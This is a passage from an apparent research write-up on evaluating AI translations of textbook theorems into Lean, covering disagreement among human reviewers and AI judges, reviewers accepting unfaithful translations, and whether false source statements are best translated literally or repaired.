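But reviewers disagree too. Of the agent's 67 rejected translations, one of Zhang and colleagues' reviewers considered 22 faithful and another 18. A third scored 62 of them and considered 8 faithful. The three reviewers gave the matrix exercise 10, 5 and 2. Some disagreements are about principle. One exercise is to prove that x ↦ (x, 1) is an injective homomorphism. The Lean version states only that the map is injective, because the map's type already guarantees that it is a homomorphism. Both judges gave this translation 10, while the reviewers gave it 7, 10 and 6.

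A majority can also be wrong. Lean checks showed that the reviewers had accepted at least three unfaithful translations, including one that omits the hypothesis a ≤ b and is therefore false when b < a. Reviewers therefore benefit from having a prover and a counterexample finder.

A dataset's makers need to write down how faulty source statements should be translated, because reviewers and judges cannot decide this consistently case by case. Zhang and colleagues flagged 18 of the 227 textbook statements as false, incomplete or unclear. Two of them claim that a product of two spaces is compact only if both factors are, which is false when one factor is empty and the other is not compact. GPT-6 Astra translated this literally, while Claude Opus 5.5 added the assumption that the factors are non-empty. As judge, GPT-5.2 gave the literal version a score of 10 and rejected the repaired one. For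 a prover's training set, the repaired version is the useful one, because the literal version has no proof.
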